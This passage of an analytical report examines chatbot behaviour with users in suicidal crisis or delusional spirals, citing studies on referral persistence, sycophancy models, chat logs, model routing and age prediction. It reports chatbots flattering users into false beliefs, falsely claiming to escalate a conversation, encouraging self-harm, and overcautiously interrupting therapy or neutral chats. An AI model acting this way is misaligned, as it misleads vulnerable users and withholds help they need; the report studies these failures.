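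The test also can't distinguish a chatbot that has stopped trying to refer the user from one that is delaying the referral until a better moment. A counsellor who listened for five minutes after the first refusal, and then brought up the helpline again, would get the lowest possible score for persistence. Claude returned to the referral in three-quarters of conversations after the change of subject, which suggests that it had not abandoned the referral entirely, while DeepSeek almost never returned to it.

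All the chatbots were weak at asking users what was stopping them from seeking outside help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged users to seek it, only 2% asked. The letter writer may be afraid that a helpline will send the police, or may have had a bad experience with one before. Repeating a helpline's number addresses neither problem. Training for lay gatekeepers teaches them to find out what the obstacle is and help the person get past it.

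How often a chatbot repeated its referral depended far more on the model than on how much danger the user was in. After refusing a referral, users who said they intended to act received on average only 1.26 more referrals than users who wished they were dead. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a model, the newer one stopped referring sooner, and in OpenAI's two lines persistence fell by about half. The data can't show why, but a company may have decided that nagging drives people away, or may not have noticed the change.

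These results come from the underlying models, without the instructions and safety features that companies add to their apps. The test did not include Anthropic's helpline banner, for example, so users of the Claude app may see more referrals than the table shows. The user messages in the test also followed a script, while real users soften their refusals, explain them or change their minds.

### Refusal and the user who needs help

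Refusing makes sense when the user may be a wrongdoer. If someone asks how to hurt other people, withholding the answer protects the potential victims, and the person asking is owed little help. In a suicidal crisis, the person asking is also the potential victim. Withholding dangerous details still protects them, but ending the conversation removes a source of support just when they have asked for it.

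Filters built for the first situation can fail badly in the second. A crisis response is supposed to direct people to help, but in the RAND study where Gemini withheld a basic suicide statistic, ChatGPT declined to answer directly when asked for the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts.

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that companies design chatbots' crisis responses largely to avoid liability. In their view, a crisis is "exactly the wrong moment" for a chatbot to refuse emotional support. A standard referral may also discourage a teenager who is opening up for the first time, or suggest help that the user can't afford or has already tried.

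Kaveladze and colleagues propose modelling chatbots on community helpers, such as teachers, religious leaders and peers who learn to recognise a crisis, calm the person and connect them with care. Such a chatbot would ask directly about risk and keep talking while it makes a referral. It would look for a next step the user will accept, such as a local support group, and could let the user practise a call to a crisis line before making it. It would also say openly that trained people are more reliable, and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objects. They limit the proposal to adults and older adolescents.

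Practising the call helps someone who knows they should phone but is too frightened to, so it is a good example of design for people who don't act as a careful user would. The evidence for the proposal as a whole is weaker. It includes a survey in which most people who had used a chatbot during a crisis wanted as much help as possible and worried less about harm. These respondents probably trusted chatbots more than other people do, since they had chosen to use one in a crisis, and the survey could not include anyone who had died.

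The paper suggests legal protection for developers who follow agreed guidelines. This would benefit Microsoft, where half of the 14 authors worked during at least part of the writing. That doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reason to want evidence from other sources. The criticism also applies to fewer products than it did. In the September test, all but the three most persistent chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82% of their replies to refusals.

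Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that an abrupt refusal can itself harm a distressed person by making them feel rejected or ashamed. They suggest that a chatbot explain its limits before a crisis arises. When it has to refuse, they suggest that it acknowledge the user's feelings, explain the rule in plain words, make clear that the limit is not the user's fault, and offer two to four safe ways forward. If asked for the farewell letter, the chatbot would say that it can't write one and that the user did nothing wrong by asking, then offer to help them write to a relative or plan a call.

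Ni and Yang offer a theory and one anonymous user's account, but no data on how often refusals do harm. One of their sample closing lines includes "when you come back, we can keep building on what's working." This is kinder than a hard stop, but it encourages the user to return to the chatbot instead of turning to another person.

### When safety advice interrupts therapy

A crisis referral or calming exercise can also be the wrong response. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on 250 moments from invented sessions of prolonged exposure therapy. In this treatment for post-traumatic stress, patients describe a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the distress to learn that they can bear it. Three other models scored the replies.

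Nearly all the replies acknowledged the patient's distress, but many then interrupted the exercise by telling the patient to notice the room around them, saying "you are safe" or recommending a crisis line. A therapist following the protocol avoids these interruptions because they teach the patient to escape from the memory. One model treated a patient's memory of a hostage-taking as a live emergency and told the patient to follow the authorities' instructions.

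The replies were worst in the highest-risk scenarios. Three of the four models scored between 0.75 and 0.83 for therapeutic appropriateness in routine scenarios, but between 0.22 and 0.33 when the patient seemed to be in imminent danger, which was the case in only six scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72, although another table in the paper gives the lower score as 0.33.

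In a separate test, the models had to help a client question an unhelpful thought and replace it with a more balanced one. Suhas and colleagues used 146 such exercises, then added statements of distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to 29 everyday ones. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, completed 92% of the original exercises but only 71% of the versions with added distress. Sonnet completed nearly all of these versions but often added a check on the client's safety, and its score for avoiding unnecessary safety content fell from 0.99 to 0.61. The results for the other two models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, changed little, and Suhas and colleagues call them robust.

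This verdict is hard to accept for a chatbot that someone uses alone at home. If a user mentions thoughts of hurting themselves and the chatbot moves straight on to their worries about housework, it has completed the exercise but ignored the most important thing they said. Sonnet's safety check would be a distraction if a therapist were already managing the risk, but it might be the most useful part of the reply if nobody else knew about the risk.

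The experiment doesn't show that safety training caused the failures, because it didn't compare the same model with and without that training. No patients took part, and the three judges often disagreed about what was therapeutically appropriate, with one giving an average score of 0.52 and another 0.90. The examples do show that the same response can help in one context and harm in another. A grounding exercise that might help the letter writer through the next ten minutes can undo a patient's progress during exposure therapy.

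### The case for firm limits

Unlike chatbots, clinicians accept a duty of care and enforceable rules about when to intervene, and they can arrange to see the patient again. According to Anthropic's user-safety protocol, Claude is not intended to provide diagnoses, therapy or treatment recommendations. A chatbot that works through a safety plan with a suicidal user comes close to providing this kind of care, and the user and the company might not know when it has started to do so.

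A supportive conversation can also become a substitute for care. A user might feel calmer after talking to a chatbot at night and go to sleep, which is a good outcome for that night. But if this happens every night for a month, nobody who could treat them finds out that they are ill. Nepal and colleagues found that the chatbots that stopped referring users to outside help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. The correlation was strong (−0.80), but the study compared only 17 chatbots and did not show that users relied on them.

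Firm limits are also easier to verify. A tester can check whether a fixed message appeared, but has to judge whether a supportive reply was good. When clinicians rated replies for OpenAI, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A regulator could enforce a rule requiring a hotline number much more easily than one requiring a helpful conversation.

Conversation with a chatbot may sometimes add to the danger a user is in. AB 1988, a California bill from April 2026, concerns "crisis interruption pauses" for companion chatbots. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites evidence that these products can draw vulnerable users into a feedback loop that reinforces harmful beliefs. If a companion has agreed for weeks that the user is a burden, more conversation with it is unlikely to help. A pause that connects the user with a counsellor would interrupt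 the loop without leaving them alone, as only locking the chat would.

Designers can resolve much of the dispute by setting firm limits on what a chatbot writes while letting the conversation continue. Whiteside wants chatbots to have hard stops on encouraging harm or romanticising suicide, but also to guide users through calming steps. A chatbot could similarly keep talking to the user but refuse to write the farewell letter, however often the user asks. Testers could verify that limit almost as easily as a hard stop, by checking whether the chatbot ever writes the letter.

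### Do people follow referrals?

A referral protects a user only if it leads to contact with someone who can help. Nepal and colleagues note that most people do not call a crisis line when a search engine shows them one, and that programmes to encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour. People with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help.

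In 2017, the peer-support app Koko tested a way to increase the use of crisis services. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock) reports results for 1,580 users whose posts the app classified as signs of a crisis. All saw a list of crisis services. The app then asked the treatment group how likely they were to use one, and only 21.8% said "very likely". Common reasons for not using one were that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

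Users who said they were unlikely to use a crisis service could choose their reason from a menu and read a short reply. Someone afraid of a police visit, for example, learned that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. When the app followed up several hours later, reported use of crisis services was 23% higher in the treatment group than in the control group.

This is encouraging, but only 41% of participants answered the follow-up, and the app did not confirm that anyone had contacted a service. Those who did not answer were slightly more likely to be at high risk. Morris also co-founded Koko. Even so, the method addresses a problem that current chatbots mostly do not, and a language model could respond to far more reasons than a menu can list.

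A Dutch trial shows why stated intentions are a poor substitute for behaviour. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) studied visitors to a helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but little wish to contact the helpline. One group read a message that addressed their particular reason for not contacting it, and the other read general advice.

| Outcome | Tailored message | General advice |
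|---|---|---|
| Average stated likelihood of contacting the helpline, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 2.78 | 2.55 |
| Used the direct link to the helpline | 33.1% | 35.7% |

The tailored message made people say they were more likely to contact the helpline, but the difference in link use was small enough to be due to chance. Some people may have contacted the helpline later, which the trial could not track. Using the link also does not guarantee speaking to a counsellor, since a visitor can leave before anyone answers.

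About a third of each group used the link, even though they had started out reluctant. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the website's self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. One possible reason for the difference is that the trial ended with a choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". The comparison is only suggestive, because people who volunteer for a study and finish it are not typical. But if the buttons did make the difference, a chatbot might direct more users to a helpline with a well-placed button than with persuasive text.

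The choice between a hard stop and a continuing conversation depends partly on these rates. Suppose contact with a human helper has a benefit of 100 for a user in crisis, and 20% of users make contact after a hard stop. The average benefit is then 20. If a supportive conversation makes some people feel that they no longer need to call, and the share falls to 15%, the conversation must have a benefit of about 6 for each of the others to match the hard stop. If the chatbot asks what is holding people back and the share rises to 25%, the conversation is better even if it does nothing for those who don't call. Neither trial tested a conversation with a modern chatbot, so they can't show which case is more realistic.

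### What company scores measure

OpenAI reported that an October 2025 update raised the share of replies meeting its own standard from 77% to 91% in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The share that fell short dropped by about 61%, from 23% to 9%, which is close to the 65% reduction OpenAI estimated for real conversations.

OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that were likely to make its models fail, and says that the error rates are not representative of ordinary use, so the result doesn't mean that one suicidal user in eleven got a bad reply. An automated grader checked the replies against a detailed guide to desired and undesired behaviour, which the company reviewed with outside mental health experts. In a separate comparison of 630 replies, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. This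 makes it less likely that the improvement is only an artefact of the automated grading.

Anthropic's December 2025 figures show how much a score depends on the test. When a single message showed clear risk, Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately 98.6% of the time and the older Opus 4.1 did so 97.2% of the time. In conversations of several messages, Opus 4.5 scored 86% and Opus 4.1 scored 56%. Testing only single messages would have shown almost no difference between the models. Opus 4.5 also refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests on the subject, so its high score did not come from refusing everything.

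ChatGPT's 91% and Claude's 86% don't show which was safer, because the companies used different conversations and different standards. Each company also decides what counts as a good reply. If a standard required only a referral in the first reply, nearly every conversation in the September 2026 test would have passed, including those in which the chatbot never mentioned outside help again. Newer models could likewise score higher on a company's test while repeating referrals less often, if the company doesn't count repeated referrals as desirable.

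None of these scores measures what happened to users. A reply that meets every requirement can still leave the letter writer feeling dismissed, and a clumsy one may persuade them to wake their sister. To measure the effect on users, a company could randomly assign them to one of two replies that clinicians consider equally acceptable, such as one that asks what makes calling difficult and one that doesn't. It could then count how many people press the helpline button, and ask helplines for anonymous totals of how many reach a counsellor. Koko found its 1,580 participants in six weeks. A company whose chatbot has more than a billion weekly users could easily find enough people, but it would have to work out how to get meaningful consent from someone in crisis.

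## Long conversations and reinforced false beliefs

A safeguard that checks one message at a time can approve every message in a conversation that is going badly wrong. Over hundreds of messages, a chatbot may gradually stop following its safety training. It may also agree with a mistaken idea so often that the user becomes certain of it.

### Safeguards that weaken with length

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but give an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 20-turn conversations between ChatGPT and a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial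 ideas. GPT-4o's referrals to outside help peaked at the fourth turn.

Longer conversations carry more risk even if the chatbot's replies don't become less safe over time. Suppose a chatbot replies safely to 99.5% of messages from a user in crisis, and each reply is independent. Over 200 messages, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%. If the rate falls to 98% for the second hundred messages, the chance rises to 92%. Unsafe replies probably cluster in practice, which would lower both figures, but a user who talks to a chatbot all night still faces much more risk than a single-message test measures.

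OpenAI did not explain why the training degrades. One likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. Its earlier replies then act as examples to follow, so one bad answer makes another more likely.

### How agreement turns a suspicion into certainty

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and validate whatever the user says. It arises partly because companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

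Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of what such a chatbot does to a user who reasons well. In their example, the user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and the truth is that they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states a view, choosing it at random in proportion to their confidence. Someone who is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 60% of the time.
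2. The bot privately draws two relevant facts, such as news headlines. Since vaccines are safe, each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing to danger. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.
3. The bot mentions one fact. An impartial bot picks at random and reports it truthfully, while a sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the view the user has just stated, even if it has to invent it.
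4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old odds by how much likelier the report would be if vaccines were dangerous than if they were safe.

new odds of danger = old odds × P(report if dangerous) / P(report if safe)

An alarming report therefore multiplies the odds of danger by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5, and a reassuring report divides them by 1.5. A user who starts at 50% is 60% sure of the danger after one alarming report and 69% sure after two. Once the user has heard twelve more alarming reports than reassuring ones, the odds are about 130 to 1, or more than 99%.

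Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as a conversation in which the user becomes at least 99% confident in the falsehood within 100 rounds. They varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps and simulated 10,000 conversations at each setting. The rate of catastrophic spirals was close to zero with an impartial bot, rose with the share of sycophantic replies, and reached one half when every reply was sycophantic.

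The bot in the model confirms whatever the user has just said, without trying to persuade them. This makes the user more confident and so more likely to say it again. With a fully sycophantic bot, half the users end up believing the truth and half a falsehood, depending largely on what they happened to say early on. For comparison, Chandra and colleagues simulated a bot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's view. It also caused spirals, but fewer at every setting, so in the model, agreeing with users adds to the harm of inventing facts.

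### A truthful bot and a forewarned user

Chandra and colleagues tested whether stopping a chatbot from inventing things would prevent spirals. Their sycophantic bot could report only true facts, but it could choose which of two to mention. Spirals became rarer, but their rate still rose with sycophancy and was significantly higher than with an impartial bot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

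The table shows how selection misleads a user who believes the bot is impartial. The percentages follow from the model's rules and settings.

| Bot | Reports pointing to danger when the user says "dangerous" | Reports pointing to danger when the user says "safe" | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% | under 1% |
| Fully sycophantic, true facts only | 64% | 16% | about 15% |
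| Fully sycophantic, free to invent | 100% | 0% | 50% |

There is a 64% chance that at least one of two true facts points to danger, so the truthful bot usually has an alarming fact available when the user wants one. Once the user is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, the bot's choice of facts pushes them further from the truth on average.

The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies but has to estimate from the conversation how often it is sycophantic. Such users spiralled much less. Their risk was still significantly above the baseline when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, but it declined at higher levels because users can tell that a bot is sycophantic when it almost always agrees with them.

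When forewarned users talked to the truthful bot, they spiraled less often than unsuspecting users, but spirals still became more common as sycophancy increased. The truthful bot misled forewarned users more often than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected truths are harder for users to notice because they leave fewer statistical traces than inventions.

Careful reasoning is therefore not enough to protect users, because a user can correctly weigh every fact the chatbot presents and still not know which facts it left out. A disclaimer that the chatbot tends to agree with people would help some of the users who read it, but the chatbot would still select which facts to present. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose cases became widely known, both continued to spiral after they came to suspect that their chatbot was being sycophantic.

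With both remedies in place, the remaining increase can be small. Chandra and colleagues argue that it still matters at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

### How far the model can be trusted

The paper's title mentions "ideal Bayesians", but the unsuspecting user is ideal only in how they update their beliefs, and they start from the false premise that the bot is impartial. The forewarned user does not assume this, so the results for that user are better evidence that good reasoning is not enough to prevent false beliefs, even though the effect is much smaller.

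In the model, a user's risk of spiraling depends heavily on how confident they are in the falsehood at the start. Few people begin 50% confident that they live in a false universe. A user who starts 23% confident would spiral less than 3% of the time, even with a fully sycophantic bot that invents facts, because the user mostly states the truth and the bot mostly confirms it. The model therefore explains how a serious suspicion becomes certainty better than it explains how someone comes to take an outlandish idea seriously.

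However, people also raise ideas because they find them frightening or exciting, so they don't mention ideas in proportion to how likely they think they are. If the same user mentioned the 23% idea in every message, fifteen confirming replies would raise their confidence in it past 99%. In this respect, the danger is probably greater than the model predicts.

The simulated user also has no other source of information. If a user is nearly certain of the falsehood and talks to a fully sycophantic but truthful bot, 64% of the bot's reports mislead and 36% help, a net push of 0.28 reports per round towards the falsehood. Each fact from an impartial outside source offsets 0.2 reports, so one outside fact per round slows the spiral and two reverse it. A friend or a doctor could supply these facts, but people in a spiral often withdraw from others, and Torres cut ties with his family on the chatbot's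 advice.

Chandra and colleagues say their settings are arbitrary but report that other choices produce the same pattern. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a later model that adds the user's own biases and love of flattery. Sycophantic feedback amplifies the user's initial leaning once it exceeds a critical threshold, and the user can end up with either of two stable views, one of them delusional. This model is also theoretical, so estimating how often this happens to people requires data from real conversations.

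### Evidence from real conversations

Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 such cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper.

Brooks came to believe that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed his transcripts, which run to more than a million words. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to alert OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation internally. Confused users are especially likely to believe such a claim, and may then not look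 for a way to make a real report.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. A language model labelled the messages, and people checked a sample. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average for more than twice as long as it did after other messages. This could mean that romance keeps people talking, or that people who talk for longer are more attached.

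The logs also contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. These results are much worse than those of the September 2026 test, in which every chatbot recommended outside help. Most of the logged conversations were with GPT-4o, an older model, so conversation length may explain only part of the gap.

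None of these percentages apply to ordinary users, because many participants came from a support group and Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions.

The logs still don't establish whether the chatbot influenced the user or merely echoed someone who would have become delusional anyway. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, compared two statistical models of messages from 19 users, apparently from much the same logs. The model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted far better than the one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user.

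| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life, in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affects the chatbot, but the effect soon fades. After about two turns, the chatbot influences the user more than the reverse. The largest total influence over whole conversations was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This fits the idea that a chatbot imitates its own earlier bad replies, and it suggests that starting a fresh conversation could help, as long as the product's memory does not carry over the delusional material.

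Mehta and colleagues did not run an experiment, because deliberately reinforcing people's delusions would be unethical. They found that the chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. Something outside the chat, such as worsening mania, could still be influencing both the user's messages and the chatbot's.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for rates among ordinary users. The study used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one in 2,100 (0.048%) showed signs that such distortion had occurred, such as the user acting on a false belief. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of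 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations with severe potential for distortion daily.

Both rates are uncertain. The classifier's rating was within one severity level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the category is so rare that confusing even a few moderate cases with severe ones could change the rate a lot. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it would miss a belief that grew over several chats or that the user acted on without mentioning it again. The rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's weekly estimate for signs of psychosis or mania because they count conversations, while OpenAI's estimate counts users.

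Claude most often risked distorting reality by validating what the user already believed, and less often by inventing things outright. This supports the point from the truthful-bot simulation that better factual accuracy alone will not solve the problem. In most of the patterns that Sharma and colleagues identified, the distortion escalated as the conversation went on.

### Training against sycophancy

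Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. If a company trains its model on those ratings, it rewards the behaviour it is trying to remove. Sharma and colleagues found that even a system trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favoured the more distorting answer. Companies therefore need training data that does not depend on what pleased the user at the time, such as experts' judgements of whole conversations.

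Models have improved. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gave undesired replies in mental health emergencies over 25% less often. Kirgis and colleagues independently tested both models in ChatGPT's chat interface and found that GPT-4o showed three times as much sycophancy, escalation and other negative behaviour per turn as GPT-5. But GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. They used only 14 opening prompts for each model, and later models may behave differently. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on a further update in October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

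The Chandra model gives a rough idea of how much improvement would matter. If an unsuspecting user is already nearly certain of a falsehood, a bot that invents facts pushes them further from the truth on average when more than about 17% of its replies are sycophantic. For a bot limited to true facts, the threshold is about 42%. Accuracy and independence therefore work better together than alone. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate of 50% to 70% sycophancy for leading models in 2025, above both thresholds.

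A chatbot that agrees less with users' false beliefs should not simply argue with them more. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. OpenAI planned for ChatGPT to respond to a sleepless user who feels invincible by explaining that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommending rest. That advice may protect the user even if they still believe they are invincible.

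### Switching to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a different approach, in which ChatGPT could pass a message to a model that OpenAI considered better suited to sensitive or emotional topics. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI's Nick Turley said that the system chose a model separately for each message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had first presented this switching as a safeguard for acute distress, a much narrower purpose.

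Many paying users objected. One, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose the model that fits their risk tolerance. The OpenAI forum post *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* asked for a way to keep a chat on GPT-4o. The Decoder reported that neurodivergent users and people under stress, who had used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts or get through the day, got more blocked content and overcautious replies to neutral statements.

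These complaints show that routing had drawbacks for people who were not in crisis, some of whom rely on the product because their lives are difficult. But an unconditional opt-out would also let the most attached users switch off the protection. A compromise would be to route conversations only when there are strong signs of danger, and let users turn off routing for topics that are merely emotional.

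It is harder to decide whether to announce the switch. Silent switching makes people suspicious of every change in tone, and it deceives users who think they know which model they are talking to. But an announcement could feed a delusion. Some people in Moore and colleagues' sample feared that the company would erase "their" conscious chatbot, and a notice that another model had taken over might seem to confirm that fear. A short explanation before anyone is in crisis would probably do less harm than a silent switch or an unexpected notice.

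Routing individual messages to a different model also works poorly when a false belief builds slowly. A man who believes he has made a mathematical breakthrough may write about mathematics for weeks without sending a message that looks emotional. If the new model is given the old transcript, that transcript includes hundreds of replies that treat the breakthrough as real. Break reminders have a similar weakness, because the transcript is still there when the user returns.

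### Carrying warnings forward

In May 2026, OpenAI described how ChatGPT uses notes called safety summaries to carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. For example, if a user sends a worrying message on Monday and asks in a new chat on Thursday about finding a new home for their dog, a safety summary could carry the warning sign from Monday into the new chat.

OpenAI says that a model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries as short, factual notes. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a note, how much earlier context to include and how long ChatGPT should consider it. If a later conversation raises a serious concern, ChatGPT can use the note to decide whether to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or guide the user towards support. For example, on Thursday it might ask how the user is doing before discussing the dog.

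The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It does not cover a user who believes they have discovered faster-than-light travel but shows no sign of wanting to hurt anyone. The summaries therefore address forgotten warning signs much more directly than false beliefs.

OpenAI reports these improvements in safe responses based on internal tests built around difficult cases. The figures across conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time.

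| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI gives no starting rates and does not say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. If, for example, ChatGPT originally gave the intended response in 40% of long suicide and self-harm conversations, a relative gain of 50% would raise the rate to 60%, while a gain of 50 points would raise it to 90%.

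ChatGPT must have failed at least a third of these tests before the update. Its pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it started at no more than 67% if the gain was relative, or 50% if the gain was in percentage points. OpenAI designed the tests to be hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use was probably lower.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters because an error in a note can affect later conversations. An average of 4.34 could mean that many notes had small inaccuracies, or that five in six were perfect and the sixth was badly wrong. If a note mistook a fictional character's suicide plan for the novelist's own, the novelist might receive wary replies in an unrelated chat without knowing why. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without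 the notes, but that overall result could hide problems for a few people whose notes were seriously mistaken.

### The privacy cost

Users can't avoid this use of earlier conversations by turning off ChatGPT's memory, because OpenAI treats it as separate from its personalisation controls. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that safety features may draw on limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, even in a temporary chat. OpenAI may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its page on consumer data.

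This is reasonable, because someone planning suicide might turn off memory precisely to keep one conversation from affecting the next. If that also disabled the safeguard, they would lose its protection when they most needed it. But many people turn off memory because they have something private to say, and they may reasonably assume that the setting covers everything. If they later learn that it doesn't, they may stop confiding in the chatbot.

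Keeping the summaries for only a short time reduces the privacy risk. A message sent on Monday is highly relevant on Thursday but much less useful to ChatGPT a year later, when a leak could still do harm. OpenAI does not publish how long it keeps the summaries, so users can't judge this trade-off.

OpenAI's announcement also mentions no way to read or correct a summary. Letting users see the summaries would help the novelist, though a frightened user might take a summary about themselves as evidence of surveillance. A product could instead tell the user in general terms that it is responding more cautiously because of an earlier conversation, and ask whether it has misunderstood. Any opt-out could take effect after a few days, so that someone in an acute crisis could not remove the protection immediately but a user with a settled objection could still remove it later.

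## Stronger defaults for minors, and alerts to parents and trusted contacts

A chatbot company that gives every user the same protection doesn't need to know anything about them. But a setting strict enough for a 14-year-old would stop a 40-year-old novelist from getting help with a love scene, and one loose enough for the novelist would let the 14-year-old start a sexual role play. Giving minors more protection avoids this, but the company then has to work out which users are minors, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

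Whether a protection should apply to everyone or only to some users depends on how much adults would lose. They lose almost nothing if a chatbot can never claim to be human, so that rule can apply to everyone. Many adults want romantic role play, so a ban on it makes more sense for a group that the company can identify. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had originally specified one ideal behaviour for all ChatGPT users, and had begun adding protections for users it knew were minors as the product grew.

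### Deciding who gets more

There are at least five ways to decide who gets extra protection. The table uses ChatGPT's rules as the example.

| Basis | What goes in | What changes | Cost of missing someone | Cost of including someone wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated age | Age entered at sign-up | Teen settings from the start | A child who claims to be 19 gets the adult version | An adult who mistypes loses some content |
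| Predicted age | Age of the account, hours of use, topics, stated age | Teen settings, plus a prompt to verify | A minor gets the adult version | An adult has to prove their age |
| Identity check | Selfie, government ID or both | Teen settings end for verified adults | A minor who passes loses the teen settings | An adult who can't pass stays in teen mode |
| Parent's settings | A link between two accounts | Quiet hours, feature limits, alerts | A teenager without a link has no alerts | A harmful parent gains some control |
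| User's request | A contact chosen in advance | The contact may receive an alert | Someone who never signs up has no contact | A false alarm exposes a private matter |

Stated age is the easiest basis to use, but also the easiest to lie about. ChatGPT therefore also predicts users' ages, a feature OpenAI introduced in January 2026 in *Our approach to age prediction*. If the prediction moves an adult's account into teen mode, the account stays active and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an outside company, Persona, checks the user's selfie or ID, deletes it within seven days, and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age.

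Adults still have to show their face or a document to a company they may never have heard of. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reported that OpenAI called this "a privacy compromise for adults" that was worth making. Mistakes in the identity check may also last longer than mistakes in the age prediction, because OpenAI can revise a prediction as new signals arrive but stops predicting once a user has verified. A 16-year-old who passes the selfie check may therefore keep the adult version until they turn 18.

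### How often age prediction is wrong

OpenAI's pages on age prediction give no error rates. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder, OpenAI's system classified about 12% of minors as adults when ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors were getting the adult version. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had strengthened the system with new signals, so the rate may have changed.

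The system can also mistake adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who got stuck in teen mode. If the system misclassified 5% of about 1.1 billion weekly adult users, teen mode would contain 55 million adults alongside 88 million correctly classified minors, so nearly four in ten accounts there would belong to adults. At a 1% error rate, about one in nine would.

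OpenAI applies the teen settings when it is unsure of someone's age. This catches more minors, but more adults have to verify their age. The trade-off is easier than in crisis detection because roughly one user in twelve is a minor, while perhaps one in several hundred is in crisis.

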